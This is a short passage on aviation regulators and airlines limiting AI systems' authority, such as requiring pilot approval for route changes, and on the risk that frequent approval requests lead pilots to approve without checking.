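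Regulators and airlines can limit an AI system's authority. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how safety-critical AI systems can be. An airline could let a system recommend a change of route but require the pilot's approval to fly it. Such limits remove the worst consequences of some faults but give the crew more work. If the system asks for approval dozens of times on every flight and is nearly always right, pilots may start to approve its requests without checking them. Requiring approval therefore works best for a few important decisions that a pilot has time to judge.
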